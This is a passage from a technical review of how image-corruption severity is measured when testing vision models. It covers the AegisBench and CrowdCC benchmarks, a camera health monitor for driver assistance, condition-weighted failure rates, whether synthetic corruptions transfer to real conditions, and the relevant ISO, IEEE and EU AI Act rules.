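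Setting a separate limit for each corruption avoids the worst of this problem, which is why the human-based requirements used a different threshold for each one. A noise limit like those in the CIFAR-10 experiments can also serve as a minimum requirement, as long as readers don't assume it covers blur or fog.

### Severity in AegisBench and CrowdCC

Two benchmarks from 2026 measure severity without assuming that corruptions with equal values are equally difficult. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) tests detectors that search drone images for missing people. It simulates nine conditions, including smoke, dust, rain and low light, at three levels each.

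Each of the nine conditions except rain has one statistic that must change steadily from level to level. For low light it is average brightness, for motion blur it is edge strength, and for smoke and dust it is RMS contrast, the spread of brightness values within the image. A program checks the average of each statistic over a fixed set of 20 images, and all eight conditions pass. Rain has no suitable statistic because the streaks add edges while the simulated veil of rain blurs others away, so its levels are defined by settings such as the number of streaks per megapixel.

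Vinaykumar and Kamasani warn against using image statistics such as RMS contrast to compare conditions. In their experiment, smoke and dust at the highest level leave almost the same RMS contrast (0.0475 and 0.0489). Yet on SARD, a set of staged rescue scenes, the detector YOLOv11 finds 39.1% of the people in smoke and only 5.8% in dust. Detection is worse in dust than in smoke in all 18 combinations of detector, dataset and level. The two simulations differ in colour, haze texture and added grain, and the experiment doesn't separate these causes. The results are another case where performance differs greatly despite nearly equal values of an image measure, though they don't test RMSE directly, because RMS contrast is not a distance from the clean image.

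How severe a blur is also depends on the size of the people in the image. AegisBench scales blur to the width of the frame, so at the highest level it is 100 pixels long on the large images of the HERIDAL dataset and 16 pixels long on those of SARD. Most people are about 32 to 96 pixels across in both datasets. The three detectors find at most 0.3% of the people in the blurred HERIDAL images and 33% to 48% in the blurred SARD images. Vinaykumar and Kamasani therefore advise reporting the image size and the typical target size with any result on blur or rain.

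*CrowdCC* (Hasan and Peng, 2026) tests 26 models that estimate how many people are in a picture, using 23 corruptions at three levels. It scales some of these corruptions to the crowd, for example by setting the length of motion blur relative to the typical distance between neighbouring heads in each picture.

Among the other corruptions, low light and video compression are calibrated with ordinary engineering settings, such as an exposure multiplier. Rain and snow keep colour and contrast within the ranges found in real bad-weather photographs. Examples are also reviewed to check that the annotated heads are still visible. Seven of the corruptions move or hide people, so the annotations for these are updated to avoid the outdated boxes that distort detector scores under the elastic transformation.

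Hasan and Peng state that the levels are ordered only within each corruption, so two corruptions at the same level are not necessarily equally difficult. Averaged over models, datasets and levels, defocus in the distant part of the scene raises the counting error by 99%, while cast shadows raise it by 11.5%.

They also ran the models with most calculations in 8-bit numbers, as small devices often do. On one dataset, STEERER-HRNet had the lowest error on corrupted pictures at full precision, but PET had the lowest error on the same pictures at 8 bits.

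### Faults that pixel measures can catch

Pixel measures are still useful for checking the test itself. They take little compute, and two laboratories with the same image files get the same result. That result doesn't change when a new model comes out, and a developer can't improve it by training on the test corruptions.

Pixel distortion is measured independently of the model, which helps to show whether an odd result comes from the test or from the model. Becker and colleagues measured a simulated fault in gamma correction, the step that adjusts how a camera converts light into brightness values. Its PSNR is 14.5 dB at level 1, 29.8 dB at level 2 and 16.6 dB at level 3, so level 2 is the mildest of the three. Without these measurements, a detector that did better at level 2 than at level 1 might seem oddly robust. The PSNR of another simulated fault, a broken sensor, stays between 19.05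 and 19.12 dB at all five levels, so changing the level has almost no effect on the amount of pixel distortion.

The same check can reveal software changes. If a new version of a corruption program shifts the PSNR of level 3 noise from 16 to 20 dB on the same pictures, results from the two versions are not comparable. Becker and colleagues recommend reporting the software, its severity settings, the choice of images and the distortion measures used. For combined corruptions, they also recommend reporting the order, which matters because blur smooths away noise already in the image but does not affect noise added later.

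### A camera monitor for driver assistance

A system that has to trigger a fallback needs a score it can compute from the current image alone. Aher (2026), in *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis*, proposes one for driver-assistance cameras. A small neural network estimates the severity $s_i$ of twelve kinds of damage, each from 0 to 1, and a formula combines them into a health score:

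$$H=\prod_{i=1}^{12}(1-s_i)^{k_i}.$$

The exponents $k_i$ are risk weights that Aher chose by judgment. They range from 0.76 for JPEG compression to 1.84 for a covered lens. At a severity of 0.3, fog alone ($k=1.30$) gives a health score of 0.63, a covered lens alone gives 0.52, and both together give 0.33. Scores of 0.9 and above count as healthy, and scores below 0.6 as critical.

The network learned from driving pictures with simulated damage, and the target for each picture came from the same formula. Its average error of 0.064 therefore shows that it can recover the formula's value from a picture, but not that the formula measures danger.

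Aher compared the monitor with an object detector, YOLOv8, while raising the severity of each type of corruption from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The monitor warned when $H$ fell below 0.8, and Aher counted the detector as having failed when its score dropped by more than 20%. Seven types of corruption made the detector fail, and in all seven the monitor warned first, at a severity 0.47 lower on average.

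That result means little without a false-alarm rate, which Aher doesn't report. The monitor also warned about the five kinds of damage that never made the detector fail. A monitor that warned at the slightest damage would pass the same test with an even longer lead, and this one nearly did that for JPEG compression. It warned 0.9 ahead of the failure on a severity scale from 0 to 1, so the severity was at most 0.1 at the time of the warning. The formula gives a health of 0.92 at a severity of 0.1, so the network warned about images that were healthy by its own training target.

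The health score and the detector's score generally fell together as damage increased, with correlations of 0.99 for both rain and low light. As in the CIFAR-10 experiments, such values are easy to reach when both quantities change steadily with the severity setting. The two exceptions are more informative, with correlations of only 0.25 for a covered lens and −0.91 for defocus blur. The correlation was low for a covered lens, the damage with the largest exponent, because covering part of the view lowers the detector's score only if an object is behind the cover.

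Aher also compared the monitor with other signals and reported correlations of 0.95 for the monitor's health score, 0.90 for the detector's own confidence and 0.59 for BRISQUE. The 0.95 covers only the seven kinds of damage that made the detector fail. The separate correlations for those seven average 0.83, so the 0.95 must come from a different calculation, and it is uncertain whether the health score outperforms the detector's confidence.

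On real photographs of fog, rain and snow, the monitor recognised the type of weather with a balanced accuracy of 84.2%. Aher tested the monitor against actual detector failures only under simulated damage, and did not test whether low health scores on the real photographs went with missed vehicles. Aher acknowledges that calibration against real conditions is still to be done.

Sometimes a separate sensor can provide a simpler trigger for a warning. In AegisBench, none of the three detectors found anyone in either dataset when the light was cut to about 1/22 of its normal level. An operator can't see this failure in the output, because an empty result looks the same whether nobody is there or the detector has failed. But a drone can measure ambient light, as Vinaykumar and Kamasani point out, and warn the operator when the light falls below the level at which the detector has passed its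 tests.

### Failure rates depend on how often conditions occur

A low failure rate in testing can turn into a high one in use if the hard conditions are common where the system operates. Let $w_c$ be the share of images taken in condition $c$ and $e_c$ the share of those images on which the system fails. The overall failure rate is

$$P(\text{failure})=\sum_c w_c\,e_c.$$

Here is an invented example, with the same camera system in two places:

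| Condition | Failure rate (%) | Share of images inland (%) | Share of images on the coast (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 2 | 90 | 70 |
| Rain | 5 | 8 | 15 |
| Fog | 20 | 1 | 14 |
| Blurred lens | 60 | 1 | 1 |

The same system fails on 3.0% of images inland and about 5.6% on the coast. A plain average over the four conditions, which is how most benchmarks combine corruptions, gives 21.8%, far too high for both places.

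The weights also determine which improvement lowers the overall failure rate most. Halving the failure rate in fog lowers the overall rate by 1.4 points on the coast but only 0.1 points inland. Halving it for a blurred lens lowers the overall rate by 0.3 points in either place. RMSE measures neither $w_c$ nor $e_c$, so it can't be used to choose between these improvements, even if it ranks the four conditions perfectly.

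Real conditions also overlap, as on a rainy night with a dirty lens, so the shares have to cover combinations. Missing a pedestrian on a fast road is worse than missing a parked car, so a full risk estimate would also multiply each term by the expected harm.

Measuring $e_c$ for a rare condition takes a lot of data. If a system makes no mistakes on $n$ independent images, the highest failure rate $p$ still compatible with that result at 95% confidence satisfies

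$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

Showing that a system fails on fewer than one foggy image in 10,000 takes about 30,000 foggy images without a failure. Consecutive video frames from one foggy morning are far from independent, so the images need to come from many separate occasions. The difficulty of collecting them is a strong practical reason to add fog by computer, provided that the results carry over to real fog.

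### From synthetic corruption to real conditions

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) found that robustness to synthetic changes was at most a weak predictor of robustness to natural ones. Only training on more diverse data helped against several natural changes. But many of these natural changes were differences in subject or setting between collections of photographs, not damage to the images. The result is therefore evidence against treating a corruption score as a general measure of robustness, but weaker evidence on whether simulated snow predicts the effect of real snow.

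Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested segmentation models, which label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, pedestrian and so on. All the models had trained on Cityscapes. The researchers compared the models' scores on Cityscapes pictures altered by the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at severity level 3 with their scores on ACDC, a collection of real driving pictures taken in fog, rain, snow and darkness.

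| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation across models |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy overall, and that researchers therefore need not collect images with real ones. The first conclusion holds in a limited sense, but the second goes too far. Each point in these correlations is a model, so they show whether the synthetic test ranks models in roughly the right order. They don't show whether it gives the right size of loss, which is needed to estimate a failure rate. The correlations also use scores rather than losses, so a model that is generally better at segmentation will tend to do well on both tests.

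The results for individual conditions are less reliable. Simulated frost predicts performance in real fog better than simulated fog does. The weak result for night is unsurprising, since the brightness corruption lightens the image. The fog result matters more because simulated fog was also the main example of a large pixel change that reduces accuracy only a little. If simulated fog doesn't rank models correctly for real fog, its small effect on accuracy is no reason to expect the same of real fog.

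A gain on synthetic tests can also almost disappear on real images. Vinaykumar and Kamasani trained their detectors further on images with mild and moderate simulated darkness. At the strongest level, which the training left out, the share of people that YOLOv11 found rose from zero to 18.8%. On 300 real night images from drones, the same training raised the number found from 2 to 4 out of 759. Those images show city streets rather than rescue scenes, so darkness isn't the only reason for the low numbers, and measuring its effect would require a daytime comparison. The difference was milder for Michaelis and colleagues, whose training helped on real photographs, but much less than in simulated fog.

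A pixel measure can predict failures on the road only if distortion predicts performance on synthetic images and performance on synthetic images predicts performance on real ones. The second relationship is moderately strong for ranking models on a broad mix of conditions, but weak for some of the conditions that matter most to drivers.

### Standards and law

Under ISO/IEC 24029, the international standards series on the robustness of neural networks, a pixel measure can help define a test but can't replace its result. ISO (2021) began the series with an overview of existing methods. In part 2, on mathematical proof, ISO (2023) asks for a clearly defined set of inputs, with limits on the relevant properties. Its example for a face detector includes faces at least 40 pixels wide and high, with more than 70% of the face visible.

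Part 2 also allows "proxy specifications" to stand in for environmental changes such as weather and lighting. A limit on pixel change could be one such specification. But the developer must then prove that the network's output stays stable within the limit, so the distortion measure only sets the range over which the proof must hold.

Part 3 of the draft, on statistical testing, requires developers to set a threshold in advance, either for the drop in performance or for the share of tests that the system fails (ISO, 2025). It recommends that they describe and justify the type and intensity of each disturbance. They must test disturbances separately where possible, and also in meaningful combinations. If they change a network's numerical precision for deployment, the draft recommends checking that it still meets the thresholds. CrowdCC's ranking of models changed in this situation.

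The draft's closest equivalent to a distance measure is a method that estimates the smallest change that can alter a network's decision. The draft recommends this method only for comparing models, not for assessing robustness in absolute terms. Unlike RMSE, the estimated distance depends on the network being tested.

The draft also notes that a change in the mix of conditions can affect performance. Its example is a speech recogniser designed for equal numbers of male and female speakers, whose overall performance may change if 80% of the speakers are male. The calculation is the same as for the camera on the coast. The draft also counts a handover to a human operator as a way to achieve robustness. A developer who uses one has to test how accurately the system detects the conditions that should trigger it. For a monitor like Aher's, that means measuring missed warnings and false alarms.

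ISO closed the vote on part 3 on 28 April 2026 but still listed the part as a draft in June, so its requirements may change.

For road vehicles, ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise when every part works as designed but the design can't cope with the situation, for example when low sun dazzles a camera. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), a publicly available specification that is not yet a full standard, extends vehicle safety guidance to AI. Both address dangerous vehicle behaviour. In a safety analysis, a distortion value could help describe the dazzling light, but it couldn't show how the vehicle responds.

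IEEE 2020-2024 is an image quality standard that sets out objective test methods for automotive cameras (IEEE, 2024). IEEE released it in March 2025 (IEEE, 2025). In *IEEE 2020*, Imatest, a testing company whose experts helped to write the standard, lists flare and geometric calibration among the properties covered. On its page, the IEEE Standards Association's *P2020*, the working group explains that the standard is needed because existing ways of evaluating images don't necessarily suit automotive computer vision. These tests can show that a camera delivers a sharp, undistorted picture, but not whether a particular network will recognise a cyclist in it.

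Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It sets no numerical threshold and names no image quality measure. Developers must state the accuracy of their system in its instructions for use, so a PSNR value alone would not meet this requirement.

These duties do not yet apply. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* lists Article 15 among the provisions whose dates the European Commission proposed to change, and the final amendments are now in force. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the duties for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as remote biometric identification, now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI that is part of a regulated product or serves as its safety component, the start date is 2 August 2028, according to the law firm VDA.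 The Act leaves most requirements for cars to EU vehicle legislation.
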